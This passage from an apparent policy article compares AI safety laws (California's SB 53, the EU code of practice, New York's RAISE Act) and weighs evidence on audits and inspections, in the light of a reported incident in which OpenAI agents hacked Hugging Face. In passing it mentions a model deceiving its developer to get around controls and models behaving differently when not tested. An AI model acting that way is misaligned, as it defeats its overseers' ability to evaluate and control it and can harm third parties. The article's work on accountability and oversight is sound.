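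Contact with staff is also limited. According to NPR, if an employee approaches Apollo without being on OpenAI's approved list, Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation. Few employees with information that could embarrass OpenAI are likely to approach Apollo so soon after the October dismissals. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen. In October, METR had described a more ambitious standard, under which outside researchers would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions.

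### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls it the first American law to regulate developers of frontier models. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework that covers catastrophic risks from internal use as well as from public release. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, which gives an outside body some information about models that customers never see.

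Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice. Its safety chapter comes close to requiring Schuett's three lines of defense. Companies that sign must decide who owns each serious risk, who supports and monitors those owners, who provides independent assurance, and who oversees them all. They must also promote a healthy risk culture. The code's examples of this include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they feel able to raise concerns, and reporting channels that people use.

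New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law but doesn't take effect until January 2027.

| | EU code and related law | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody's life is in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whom the law protects from retaliation | Workers, including those of contractors and suppliers, under the EU's whistleblower directive | Employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and many independent contractors, under the state's existing labour law |

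SB 53's reporting duty is narrow. Most of the incidents it covers involve death or injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. But one category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's agents met that definition. The European code is easier to apply because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches as a separate category, with five days allowed for a first report.

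SB 53's whistleblower protection would cover some safety researchers but not a tester at Irregular or a freelance data worker. It might not cover an engineer on a launch team either, if managing catastrophic risk isn't part of her job. The law protects reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. It doesn't list outside evaluators, so an employee who tells METR too much can't count on its protection.

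SB 53 helps employees who expect their warnings to be ignored. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, update them every month on what the company has done, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The law doesn't require companies to open this channel to contractors, but they could easily do so.

European law offers suppliers' staff the broadest formal protection, but a data worker in Malaysia would probably struggle to use it, especially if she didn't know which developer she was working for.

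California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older legal ideas. The attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he wants a court to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. He is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

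The fines alone are unlikely to change much. Even SB 53's maximum of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer large enough to face it. A court order on monitoring or secure testing could matter far more, because it would take some of those decisions away from executives who have an interest in launching. OpenAI replied that it was being singled out in the suit over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google support that, but they don't explain why OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

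Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, other companies will have a reason to do what their documents say, though they could also respond by promising less.

### Does any of this prevent accidents?

The three-lines model is popular but almost untested. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors around the world, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk, though there was some evidence for internal audit on its own. In a survey of 37 German multinationals, managers whose units had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than other managers did. Their perception may have been right, but passing an audit could also make managers feel safer even if the risk had not fallen.

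NASA's experience with separate safety offices is discouraging. The Rogers Commission recommended one after Challenger, and NASA created it, but the safety staff still depended on the shuttle programme for money and did little to challenge its managers before Columbia was lost. After that accident, investigators called for an engineering authority independent of the programme, and the shuttle then flew 22 more missions safely. This record proves very little. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate the chance of 22 safe flights in a row was already

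(1 − 2 ÷ 113)²² ≈ 0.68, or 68%.

The evidence for inspections is better. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared Californian workplaces that the state had randomly chosen to inspect with similar ones that it hadn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces. Unlike staff at METR or Accenture, those inspectors worked for the government and could impose penalties.

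An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat is even more relevant to embedded evaluators. Factories there normally chose and paid the firms that audited their pollution, and these auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, tested a different system at some factories, in which auditors were randomly assigned, paid from a central fund and sometimes checked by other inspectors. The new auditors reported more truthfully, and their factories then polluted less. This is good evidence for the pooled funding that Anthropic says it favours in the long term. It is also a reason to let somebody other than the developer choose the evaluator, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has done.

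AI models may behave differently outside a test, so auditors can't measure their safety as directly as inspectors measure what comes out of a chimney. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results apply much beyond the specific settings in which a model was tested. An honest and well-funded evaluator could therefore still approve a dangerous model. Evaluators can more reliably check whether a company has kept its promises, such as monitoring a training run or telling its directors about a warning.

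The effect of reporting duties is harder to measure, because a good reporting rule increases the number of recorded incidents, as openness did in the hospitals Edmondson studied. A regulator that treats every increase as a sign of danger will discourage companies from reporting. Regulators also need staff who can understand the reports, and in late 2025 California's attorney general was still planning to hire an AI expert.

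Critics argue that these rules produce paperwork instead of safer practice, as Challenger's launch reviews did. Stelling and colleagues similarly suggest that current AI frameworks may be more useful for companies' own planning than for holding them to account. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff needed a clear rule on when to halt a test more than they needed more documents.

An auditor could test whether a company uses its safety framework by choosing ten recent launches or large training runs and asking who could have stopped each one, what that person knew and when. A company that uses its framework should be able to answer within a day, from records that staff made at the time. If the company needs a month and a team of lawyers to answer, the framework probably played little part in the decisions.
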